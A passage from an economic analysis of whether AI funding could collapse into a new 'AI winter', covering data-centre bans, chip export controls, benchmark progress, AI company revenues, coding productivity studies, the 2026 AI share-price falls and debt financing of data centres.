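| Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | Banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts |
| Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua, Ohio | Banned data centres outright |
| Seven measures in Illinois | Backed a moratorium or other limits, or answered "no" to advisory questions favouring data centres |
| One community in California and one in Florida | Banned data centres or new facilities |
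| One community in Nevada | Refused to allow data centres in part of the Eldorado Valley |
| One community in New Jersey | Answered "no" to an advisory question favouring data centres |
| One measure in Wisconsin | Required voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Rejected extra reviews of industrial projects, including data centres |

A limit of 25 megawatts allows a small data centre but rules out the giant sites where companies train their largest models. Even so, the restrictions have little direct effect on the industry. Ramzanali cites a count of more than 3,000 data centres planned or under construction in the United States. If each of the 40 restrictive votes had stopped one of them, the total would have fallen by just over 1%, and the developers could have looked for land elsewhere.

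State governments could do much more. New York's governor has already imposed a one-year ban on new AI data centres. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building them. Ohio has more than 200 operating data centres, and it has just elected a senator, Sherrod Brown, who campaigned against their expansion. If several large states imposed bans together, companies would struggle to find enough sites with good power connections, and their spending could fall for a year or two. Investors may have had this risk in mind when AI shares dropped two days after the election. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, connects the drop with the votes.

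Voters' reasons for rejecting data centres had little to do with whether AI works. They cited electricity costs, local control and the speed of expansion (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*), as well as pollution (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). A fall in construction for these reasons would be a funding downturn, not a winter. It might even leave companies with fewer empty data centres if demand later weakened.

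### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls reduce American companies' sales and limit the computing power available to Chinese ones. In April 2025 the government required Nvidia to get a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and the company took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for inventory and orders it could no longer use. That summer the government agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of a more powerful chip, the H200, for a 25% share, so he was evidently willing to trade some of the strategic advantage for money.

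The controls probably don't reduce total spending on AI by much. Chinese companies that can't buy American chips have a stronger reason to develop their own, and the third and largest round of China's Big Fund came after the controls began. Allison says Chinese companies have also been good at finding loopholes. An effective blockade could leave them with money and nothing suitable to spend it on, and Chinese AI investment might then fall even if the government believed in AI as strongly as ever.

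China can also restrict exports. In 2020 it put recommendation algorithms on its list of controlled technologies, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's American business. If it also curbed exports of AI models, Chinese developers would lose foreign customers, but American developers might gain some pricing power. Allison cites a comparison in which output that cost $25 from one of Anthropic's best models cost about 28 cents from DeepSeek. The curbs would not recall models that Chinese companies have already released for anyone to download.

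### Proposed bans

A ban on the most advanced AI would affect funding far more than export controls or local votes. In September 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill's definitions are broad enough to cover existing systems. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

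The bill has not become law and is unlikely to while Trump is president. In November he warned against regulations that would stifle the industry, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Rivalry with China also makes a US-only ban harder to defend, since its supporters would have to explain why China should be free to continue. An agreement with Beijing would remove much of that difficulty.

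During a pause, companies could keep running and selling their existing models, so some spending would continue. OpenAI devotes about half of its computing budget to research. If other companies do the same and a pause ended all of that research, total spending could fall by nearly half, which would be close to the drop that the strict test for a winter requires.

A ban would still not be an AI winter, because governments would be stopping the work out of fear that AI was becoming too powerful. Investors who still believed in AI would probably keep some money ready, pay high prices for shares in companies with permitted systems, and return when the ban ended. After a winter, lifting restrictions would make little difference, since nobody would be waiting to invest.

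A government halt and an AI winter could overlap in practice. A pause lasting many years might drive researchers into other fields and bankrupt companies that had borrowed to build data centres, and investors who lost money might not come back. Companies whose products had already disappointed customers could also blame the government for their troubles. To tell a halt from a winter, one would have to check whether customers kept paying for the AI that remained legal and whether investors still wanted to fund it.

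## Whether the technology is disappointing its users and funders

Earlier AI winters began with the judgement that AI did not work, which few people hold today. By late 2026, AI systems can do much of what researchers promised in the 1980s, and customers spend far more on them than they did a year ago, though growth has slowed. The evidence that buyers benefit is weaker, because AI has increased the amount of code programmers write much more than the amount of software they release. Funding could still collapse, but more likely because of prices, debts or politics than technical failure.

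Goldman (2025), in *We're not in an 'AI winter'*, describes two usual triggers for a winter: research that exposes the limits of a technique, and failure to get the technology into use. Past winters usually had both. In 2025 she saw signs of the second, with company projects stuck in "pilot purgatory" and buyers questioning their returns. But Rowan Curran of the research firm Forrester told her that large companies were adjusting their AI plans rather than pulling back.

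### What AI can now do

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that tests how well a player copes with something new. Players get no instructions, so they have to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), people could solve every game when the test came out, and the best AI systems scored below 1%. The first score below comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the others come from ARC Prize's results list.

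| Date (2026) | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 0.43 |
| 9 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 7.78 |
| 24 July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 |
| 2 September | OpenAI's GPT-6 | 99.95 |
| 17 November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 | 100.00 |

Scores depend on how the testers connect a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the Astra version of GPT-6 scored 62.7% on a standard set-up, where only the notes a model saves carry over between turns, and 99.9% on one that also preserved its hidden reasoning. Even the lower score is far above any from the spring. On the second set-up, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on that measure.

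Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games for itself, wrote them down in its own shorthand and used them to plan. The expert systems of the 1980s could not learn, and funders from that decade would have recognised Astra's abilities as what they had been promised. Scores have also risen greatly on ARC-AGI-2, an older test made of grid puzzles. The small model that won a 2025 contest solved 24% of the puzzles, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%.

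AI has also taken over much of programming. The share of code changes labelled as AI-written at one mid-sized software company rose from almost nothing to about 90% by April 2026 (He, Agarwal and colleagues, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 2026).

These results have limits that matter to a buyer. ARC Prize does not call Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work. Astra's best run also cost about $19,000, while the human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. A high score does not guarantee satisfied users, either. GPT-6.2 had a poor reception, and one early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and did not recommend it over an Anthropic model for coding (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

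### What customers are paying

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Revenue also rose by less in dollars, $5.4 billion compared with about $7 billion the quarter before. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by roughly $600 million, but without them growth would still have been only about 52%.

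The company also made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It mainly blamed computing capacity bought on short contracts, which costs much more than capacity on long ones. Without $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, it would have made a profit. A company that has to pay extra for computing at short notice probably has more customers than it planned for, so the loss is poor evidence of disappointment.

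In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth to a period when users disliked several of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If he is right, customers were switching suppliers more than giving up on AI.

OpenAI's figures are more worrying. At the end of November its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. The company had expected about $60 billion, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*. OpenAI calculates annualised revenue by adding subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent use, so it falls quickly when customers use the products less.

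Competition explains some of the shortfall. Forlini reports that Google's newest model was taking market share, and that OpenAI said its revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter on an annualised basis. But the press report that revealed the missed target also cited slowing demand from both businesses and consumers as a cause. Two flat months at one company are too little to show that customers are losing faith, though several flat quarters at all the leading developers would be strong evidence of it.

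At their latest rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $118 billion a year, about a sixth of the $730 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026. This comparison exaggerates the gap, since those four companies also sell their own AI and their data centres will last for years. Still, investors are clearly counting on much more growth.

### Code written and software released

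In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of AI's help reaches the finished product. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used public records and Microsoft's data to find when each began using an AI tool. They compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active at the same time a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

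The table shows output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for developers using all the kinds of AI tool in the study.

| Stage of production | Output (before AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, thus rose by 180%, while releases rose by only 30%.

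Programmers often adopt a new tool at the start of a busy period, which could make the tool look more useful than it is. To check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect, and Docker, which packages software to run on different computers, raised commits by 23%. Busy periods can therefore explain only a small part of the 180% increase. The increase in releases is less certain. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code released 29% more, but users of two competing agents released hardly any more than before, and Claude Code's users may have been more skilled.

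Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which software passes through a chain of stages. Each stage combines the output of the one before with further work, such as reviewing and testing. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by G and people do the same amount of work at the next, the next stage's output is multiplied by:

(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 measures how much a stage depends on the previous one's output, and the exponents reflect how poorly extra code substitutes for human effort. Demirer and colleagues fitted both to the results for autocomplete, an early tool that only suggests code as the programmer types. However large G becomes, the next stage can't grow by more than 59%. Five such steps separate lines of code from releases, so even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%.

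Newer AI agents do better because they also help with later stages, and the gap may narrow as agents take over more of the work. The developers in the study adopted their tools by the end of 2025, so the results provide little evidence about the much stronger models of autumn 2026.

Releasing more software does not guarantee more users either. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. These figures leave out software that companies write for their own use, where many of AI's paying customers may gain the most.

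A study by He and colleagues used records for 802 developers at one company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month. The researchers found a smaller gain, about 50%, when they compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI and adjusted for general trends. The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise.

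However, each reviewer had twice as many changes to check, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The company also saw almost no gain in its older code, a bad sign for established firms that depend on old software. Most firms would probably gain less than this company, which was keen on AI and put no limit on its use. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) calls the evidence on programmers' productivity mixed.

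The gap between coding and releases affects how much a funder should pay for AI. Suppose a team costs $10 million a year and makes 100 releases, at $100,000 each. If AI raises that to 130 releases, the company can spend up to $3 million on AI before a release costs more than it used to. A manager who judged AI by commits would think it was worth $18 million.

Some customers have begun to question their bills. An early Anthropic investor said companies were realizing how much they spent on its Claude models, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). A consultant described a client that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. In 1966 the ALPAC committee likewise asked whether machine translation saved money, and found human translators were cheaper. AI coding tools do better on cost than machine translation did, but by much less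 than the growth in code suggests.

### Falling prices

AI companies could also lose their funding while the technology kept improving. Competition from open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to run, could cause this. Many companies can sell access to the same model, which pushes its price down towards the cost of the computing and leaves little to pay for research. Developers of closed models then have to lower their prices too. If prices fell by 90%, customers would have to use ten times as much AI for revenue to stay the same.

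Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, told Axios that some open models were already as good "without the price tag". That may be true for routine work, but open models still lag far behind on harder tasks. In October 2026 V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, far below even Astra's score on the standard set-up.

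Established suppliers also have some protection. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that customers have built Claude Code so deeply into their systems that they can't easily replace it. The analysis also warns that a lead on benchmarks fades within months, and that Anthropic would be exposed if companies' spending on AI coding levelled off.

State strategies could make a price collapse more likely. China's government helps fund an industry that gives away capable models, and those models limit what American companies can charge. A government that mainly wanted its economy to use AI might welcome the low prices and see little reason to replace the investment lost because of them.

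### Bills that arrive before the revenue

A developer has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much it will sell. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, of which $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, the company's annual revenue would be $68 billion, slightly less than those payments. It is in no immediate danger, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

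Whether Anthropic can afford the rest depends on growth. If revenue kept rising by 47% a quarter, it would reach nearly $80 billion a quarter within a year, and the commitments would look manageable. If revenue stopped rising, the commitments would equal 13 years of revenue. Anthropic might then have to cancel orders even if its customers were satisfied, and its suppliers would lose income they were relying on. OpenAI has less room for error, since it expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year and has about $130 billion left.

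Such a collapse would meet the strict test for a winter only if funders blamed AI itself. Investors might instead say that the technology worked but was a bad business. But people may soon stop distinguishing a bad business from a failed technology, as they did when the Lisp-machine companies failed in the late 1980s.

### Dislike and disbelief

Public hostility could also reduce funding, but it is different from disappointment, because people who fear that AI will take their jobs usually assume that it works. Most people in October's Ohio poll supported a temporary ban on new data centres, while He and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day. Daily use suggests that programmers find AI useful, which is compatible with the Ohio respondents' opposition to new data centres.

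The fund managers who told Bank of America in November that companies were investing too much in AI come closer to disbelief in the technology, but they could consider AI very useful and still think $730 billion a year was too much to spend on it. Customers cancelling their subscriptions because AI had not helped them would be better evidence of disbelief.

Public dislike of AI may nevertheless weaken governments' support for it, even if officials still believe in the technology. Voters who oppose data centres are unlikely to want their taxes spent rescuing the companies that build them.

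## What the 2026 falls in AI share prices show

AI shares crashed in China between July and late October 2026, and American ones fell heavily in October and November. By early December, neither fall had visibly reduced total spending on AI. Chinese AI companies and the leading model developers had already raised more money in 2026 than in all of 2025, and Amazon, Google and others had said in October that they would increase their spending again in 2027. Private funders had not yet withdrawn much, so the falls are weak evidence about whether governments would replace lost private money, though they are better evidence about how a downturn might begin.

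### Two sets of predictions

If state strategies protect AI, the fall in share prices should have done little harm to the industry's funding, and public money should have grown where private investors withdrew. This should have been clearest in China, because Bego estimates that its government supplies more than half of the country's AI investment. Chatham House had also predicted that China would withstand a crash better than the United States.

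Anyone who thinks private investors decide whether there is another AI winter should have expected the fall in share prices to reduce spending on AI. Companies would find it harder to sell new shares, lenders would charge more interest, builders would shelve data centres, and governments would add too little to replace the lost private money.

Both sides should also have expected spending to hold up for the first few months, because companies had already signed contracts for chips, buildings and electricity. Steady spending in the autumn of 2026 therefore can't settle the argument. A government's response to a clear drop in private funding would be much stronger evidence.

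### The crash in China

The STAR50, an index of leading AI and chip companies listed in Shanghai, fell 40% in less than four months and lost about $480 billion in value, according to *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. China's main index of large companies fell about 20% from its June high. Some recent favourites fell further than either index. Shares in the robot maker Unitree halved within three months of their August debut, after small investors had ordered 8,000 times as many as were on offer to them. Shares in the chipmakers Moore Threads and MetaX, which had jumped 400% and 700% on their debuts in 2025, halved after July.

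Traders saw no single obvious trigger and blamed high prices, tax bills and the risk that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres. Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, which make optical parts for data centres, lost about 60% of their market value, partly because the US government was moving towards such a ban. Investors also worried about demand for AI and curbs on Chinese exports. Schwartz (2026), in *Why China’s AI bubble is bursting*, also cites price competition between developers of open-weight models.

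Several of these causes come from the rivalry. The prospect of an American ban on Chinese parts, which would presumably be meant to protect a strategic technology, has helped lower the share prices of two of China's most successful AI suppliers. Geopolitical competition can therefore give a government a reason to support its AI companies while also lowering their value.

The prices had also been very high before the crash. Even afterwards, the STAR50 traded at about 100 times its companies' profits over the previous year, compared with about 30 times for the Nasdaq 100, an index of large American technology companies. The STAR50's ratio had peaked at nearly 250. If the ratio and the index peaked together, the 40% fall in price alone would have brought the ratio down only to 150, so profits must have risen by about half. Share prices probably fell while profits rose, which looks more like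 the end of a speculative boom than investors deciding that the technology had failed.

### What the Chinese government did

Beijing had encouraged households to put their savings into shares, partly to help fund the AI boom. Chen Wensheng, a small-business owner in Hainan, told Reuters that he bought shares because officials seemed to support companies like Unitree, which state-backed funds had invested in. He and his friends lost money. Their experience suggests that a state strategy can enlarge a boom by persuading people that the government backs it, even when officials have promised nothing.

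Officials tried to restrain the market by cracking down on borrowing to buy shares and on high-frequency trading, and state-backed investors sold shares during rallies to slow the rise. Roman and Bertolotti recommended moderating a boom in a similar way, but the selling was evidently too small or too late. In October Wu Qing, head of the China Securities Regulatory Commission, met people from the industry to hear suggestions for improving the capital markets, but Reuters did not report any rescue.

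This restraint does not show that Beijing cared less about AI, because its strategy focuses on chips, models and their use across the economy, and a government can pay for all of these while letting shareholders lose money. But Beijing may find the losses hard to ignore for long. Goldman Sachs calculates that AI companies made up 42% of the value of Chinese shares traded on the mainland and in Hong Kong, so a fall in AI shares affects a large part of the public's savings.

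### Chinese funding after June

The best available count of Chinese AI funding ends in June 2026, just as the crash began. IT Juzi, which tracks investment in Chinese start-ups, recorded 307.7 billion yuan (roughly $43 billion) in the first half of 2026, against 150.4 billion yuan in all of 2025. The figures appear in Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies. Even if Chinese companies had raised nothing after June, their 2026 total would be twice that of 2025. Fundraising could therefore have collapsed in the autumn without the yearly figures falling until 2027.

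There are reasons to expect at least some decline. A company worth 100 billion yuan can raise 10 billion by selling new shares equal to a tenth of its existing ones. If its share price halves, it has to sell twice as many shares to raise the same sum, and its current shareholders may prefer to wait. Reuters expects the losses to slow share sales by technology companies. Hong Hao, a fund manager in Hong Kong, told Reuters that the crash would "put a stop" to many companies' plans to list. These are forecasts, and Unitree still listed in August, during the crash.

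How much a slowdown would matter depends on who supplies the money. According to Huxiu, state capital, local-government industrial funds and share sales by listed companies provide most of the funding in China's present boom. When prices fall, companies raise less from selling shares. Public funds need not shrink, though they may also lose money on their holdings, and their managers are supposed to earn a return. It would be most useful to know whether these funds bought more or less after July and whether data-centre construction slowed, but reporting on the Chinese crash concentrates on prices.

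In October Goldman Sachs put dozens of Chinese AI companies on a list of recommended shares, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Has China's AI bubble burst?* (2026) thought the downturn need not harm the country's broader AI ambitions. That is plausible, because the companies could still draw on public money and rising profits. But Wang Zhuo, a fund manager in Shanghai, thought chipmakers would end up in a price war like those in other Chinese industries. A price war could drive out investors while giving Beijing the cheap, widely used AI it wants.

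### The American fall and Nvidia's part in it

The American fall was shallower but involved far more money. Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia's shares fell 47.5%, the Nasdaq Composite 17.9% and the broader S&P 500 11.6%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Nvidia alone lost more than $2.5 trillion in value, over five times the loss on the STAR50.

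The table shows how the Nasdaq moved after its record of about 27,600 in early October. The index level on 20 November and the gaps from the record after that date are calculated from the published closing figures.

| Date (2026) | Nasdaq Composite | Below the October record (%) | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | 24,315 | 11.9 | Investors react to votes against data centres |
| 20 November | About 22,660 | 17.9 | Reports of an accounting investigation at Nvidia |
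| 27 November | 24,130 | 12.6 | Investors buy AI shares at lower prices |
| 3 December | 24,773 | 10.2 | Nvidia's chief executive faces senators' questions |
| 4 December | 24,187 | 12.4 | Nvidia's late accounts and OpenAI's missed target |

Nvidia also had problems of its own. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his job in November after a personal scandal that raised national-security concerns. Congress was also investigating how advanced Nvidia chips had reached China. On 20 November, Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was examining the company's accounting, and the shares fell 14% in a day.

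Peck (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, blames Huang's removal for sending the stock market into a correction. The timing fits the S&P 500, which fell more than 10% below its recent high on 20 November, but not the Nasdaq, which had done so on 5 November, before the scandal became public. By then, about two-thirds of the Nasdaq's eventual loss had occurred. Stanciuc reports that on that day Nvidia fell 9.3% but its competitor AMD fell 17.3%, so investors were worried about more than one company.

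The rise in Nvidia's shares when Huang returned gives a rough measure of how much his absence had lowered them. The board reinstated him as CEO on 23 November, and the shares rose by between 31% and 33%, adding nearly $1 trillion in value, according to *Nvidia stock surges 31% as Jensen Huang returns as CEO* (Hilotin, 2026). A share that had fallen from $100 to $52.50 would have recovered to about $69, so his return reversed about a third of the loss. This estimate could be too high, because investors may have been ready to buy AI shares that day anyway, or too low, because his return did not end the investigations. If it is right, other causes account for a fall of about 31%.

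Among these other causes, Bomey lists tighter credit, voters' support for data-centre moratoriums, pressure for stricter controls on chip exports and doubts about whether companies can sustain their spending on AI. It is hard to say how much each contributed. Interest rates mattered too. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.84% on 5 November to 5.02% on 4 December, and higher yields on safe bonds make shares less attractive whatever investors think of AI.

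President Trump had publicly called for Huang's reinstatement, and said afterwards that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). This was the American government's most visible step during the fall in share prices, and it cost the Treasury nothing. It is weak evidence that Washington will act to protect a strategically important company, because Trump and Huang are close personally, and urging a company to take back its chief executive is a much smaller commitment than paying for data centres that investors have abandoned.

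### The week to 4 December

AI shares partly recovered in late November. All three main American indexes rose in the week to 27 November, although the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still on track for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). The market rose early the following week, but on Friday 4 December the Nasdaq fell 2.4%, and the S&P 500 closed at 7,297, one point below its level a week earlier (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026)).

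Friday's news again combined problems specific to Nvidia with problems across the industry. Nvidia fell 7.8% after a report that it would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts with the SEC. OpenAI's sales had also fallen behind its target. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) treats the profitability of AI spending as a deeper concern than the scrutiny of Huang. The other losses that day support this view. CoreWeave, which rents computing capacity to OpenAI, fell 12%. The Japanese investor SoftBank, an early backer of OpenAI, had been up 15% in Tokyo but finished down 7%, which the Associated Press attributes partly to the news about OpenAI.

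The losses were also fairly narrow. More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, even though a surprisingly weak jobs report had raised questions about the wider economy. Anthropic's shares rose 4%, a sign that investors had not given up on AI altogether. Deutscher suggests they may have seen OpenAI's difficulties as good for its rival.

### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's shortfall

Anthropic went public on 19 November, in the middle of the fall. It raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering and nearly 14 times what the American government spent on AI in 2024. The shares sold for $83 in the offering, reached a first-day peak of $115.10 soon after trading began, and closed the next day at $88.91. That was almost a quarter below the peak but still 7% above the offering price.

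The money raised matters more to the company than the later share price. The listing proceeds, together with the cash and credit it had at the end of September, give it almost $228 billion before fees and any losses since then. That is more than three times its spending commitments for the following year. A fall in its share price won't reduce that sum, though it would mean a second sale of shares raised less money.

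OpenAI did less well. In September it set out to raise $30 billion from private investors at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, but it later lowered the target to $20 billion and the valuation to about $1.25 trillion. At the beginning of December it was still struggling to find the money. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) relays the Financial Times' report that investors complained they could not see enough of the company's finances and that it was using up cash too quickly. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion, more than Anthropic's operating losses over its whole history. An adviser to wealthy investors said that no clients wanted to take part.

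OpenAI would spend the missing $10 billion in less than three months at this year's rate, so the change in investors' attitude matters more than the sum. Since the release of ChatGPT, the company had usually raised more than it asked for. Its share listing, planned for 2027, will give a better idea of whether investors dislike the whole industry or only its second-strongest seller.

One investor in both companies said that OpenAI was the "biggest loser" from Anthropic's listing. If so, OpenAI's shortfall partly reflects investors moving to the company with better prospects. The listing raised far more than OpenAI's round fell short by, so together they do not look like a retreat from AI. But another investor told the Financial Times that the air had come out of the bubble, and a few more failed rounds at smaller developers would support that view.

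### Spending plans for 2027

There is no sign yet that the largest companies have cut their plans. Amazon, Google and others said in October that they expected to spend more in 2027, but the Nasdaq was then only about 6% below its record. The companies usually give investors full figures early in the year and have not yet done so for 2027. Those forecasts will be the first they make after the whole of the autumn's fall.

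Nvidia's sales are indirect evidence in the meantime, since the same companies are its main customers. According to Bomey, Nvidia raised its revenue outlook for 2027 and said demand was very strong when it reported its results in November. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Nvidia's 2027 financial year ends in January 2027, so an outlook for that year would cover almost none of calendar 2027. Customers can also postpone orders, and Nvidia has invested in several of the companies that place them.

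The Bank of England expects AI companies to need even more outside finance in 2027. In November, about half of the fund managers surveyed by Bank of America expected at least one very large data-centre company to announce a spending cut within six months. Both forecasts could be right, because one company could spend less while the industry's total spending and borrowing continued to grow.

### How debt could turn falling prices into falling spending

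A company keeps the cash it raised by selling shares even if their price later falls. A price fall can reduce spending more directly when companies rely on debt, because they have to find new lenders when old loans fall due and when they want to build more. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warns that the connections between lenders and borrowers have made stress in one area more likely to spread to another.

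The Bank of England estimates that the big data-centre companies will issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about two-fifths of the $730 billion the four largest spenders plan to invest. Huxiu's study estimates AI-related bond issues at more than $680 billion, presumably because it counts more kinds of borrower. The Bank also estimates that the big companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion.

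Many of these commitments involve special-purpose vehicles, which are separate companies that borrow money to build data centres. A large technology company signs a lease or guarantees part of the debt. This keeps the loan off its balance sheet, but it may still have to pay if the project fails. Outsiders find it hard to work out how much it would owe in a slump.

Higher interest rates could stop construction even when demand is good. Suppose a developer builds a data centre for $10 billion, borrowing $8 billion of it, and earns $700 million a year after running costs and depreciation. At an interest rate of 6%, it pays $480 million in interest and keeps $220 million, an 11% return on its own $2 billion. At 9%, it pays $720 million and loses $20 million. It would not build another data centre at that rate, even if customers had rented every machine in the first. Projects with fixed-rate loans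 could carry on until they had to refinance.

A fall in share prices can push rates up in this way because lenders treat the value of a company's shares as a cushion against losses. If a company has assets worth $100 billion and owes $40 billion, the assets can lose 60% of their value before lenders lose anything. If investors decide the assets are worth only $50 billion, they can lose only a further 20%. Lenders will then charge more interest or refuse to lend, even though the company's data centres have not changed.

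Investors who borrow to buy shares make the falls steeper. A hedge fund with $40 million of its own money might borrow $60 million and hold shares worth $100 million, two and a half times its own capital. If the shares fall 20% to $80 million, the fund still owes $60 million, so its own capital drops to $20 million and its shares are worth four times that. It must sell $30 million of shares to return to its original ratio, which lowers prices further. The Bank found that hedge funds had amplified recent market moves by reducing their borrowing. So far the effect on other markets has been limited, but the Bank thinks a more severe shock could force funds to sell government bonds as well.

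Among the borrowers, Google and Microsoft have profitable businesses that could pay for a good deal of construction, while CoreWeave and smaller companies like it rely much more on loans and on unprofitable customers such as OpenAI. If OpenAI ordered less computing, companies that rent machines to it would lose income they need to repay their loans, and their lenders might become more cautious with other data-centre builders. A downturn that began this way would probably reach the weaker companies well before it changed the plans of the strongest.

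The Bank also finds that government debts are rising relative to national output in many countries, which reduces governments' ability to respond to future shocks. Yields on government bonds are near two-decade highs in several advanced economies, and the Bank says AI companies' demand for capital may itself be raising interest rates around the world. The AI boom may therefore be making a public rescue more expensive.

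### Money that moves between kinds of AI company

AI companies have often lost funding without the whole field losing it. Huxiu's study tries to measure this. Its researchers took prominent companies from industry rankings, stock-exchange lists, databases of failed companies and research reports, and grouped them under 15 kinds of AI that investors have favoured since 1956, from expert systems to large language models. They recorded 1,742 funding rounds and valuations, converted the sums to 2025 dollars and totalled them by kind and year.

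The researchers could compare funding for one kind of AI with the previous year's in 84 cases, and in 14 of them it had fallen by more than half. Companies selling AI for office work raised $5.1 billion in 2021 but averaged less than $0.7 billion a year over the next two years, a fall of 86%. Funding for computer-vision companies fell 67% after 2020, and funding for AI healthcare companies fell 75% after 2021. But the Stanford AI Index figures the researchers used show that total private investment in AI has not fallen by more than 22% in any year since 2013. They conclude that money usually moves from one kind of AI to another, and that money and people left the field together only in the late 1980s.

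Some kinds of AI have recovered after years without much funding. The table uses the study's figures in 2025 dollars.

| Kind of company | Funding in an earlier low year ($ billion) | January to November 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles | 1.7 (2023) | 18.7 |
| AI chips | 0.9 (2023) | 15.4 |
| AI drug discovery | 0.1 (2022) | 8.9 |
| Leading model developers | 1.1 (2022) | 294.2 |

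The model developers had raised $93.1 billion in 2025. Even if the 2026 total includes Anthropic's listing, the rest is more than double that amount. Private funding boomed in 2026 despite the autumn's stock market losses.

When money returned to a neglected kind of AI, it usually went to fewer companies. Waymo received 68% of the self-driving money between 2024 and 2026, while Cruise, the leader in the previous boom, had received 23% of the money in that boom. Disappointment had evidently made investors choosier without convincing them that the technology was hopeless. Funders have also tolerated many missed deadlines. The researchers collected 239 public promises about AI with a target date, and only about a tenth of those that had come due were kept on time.

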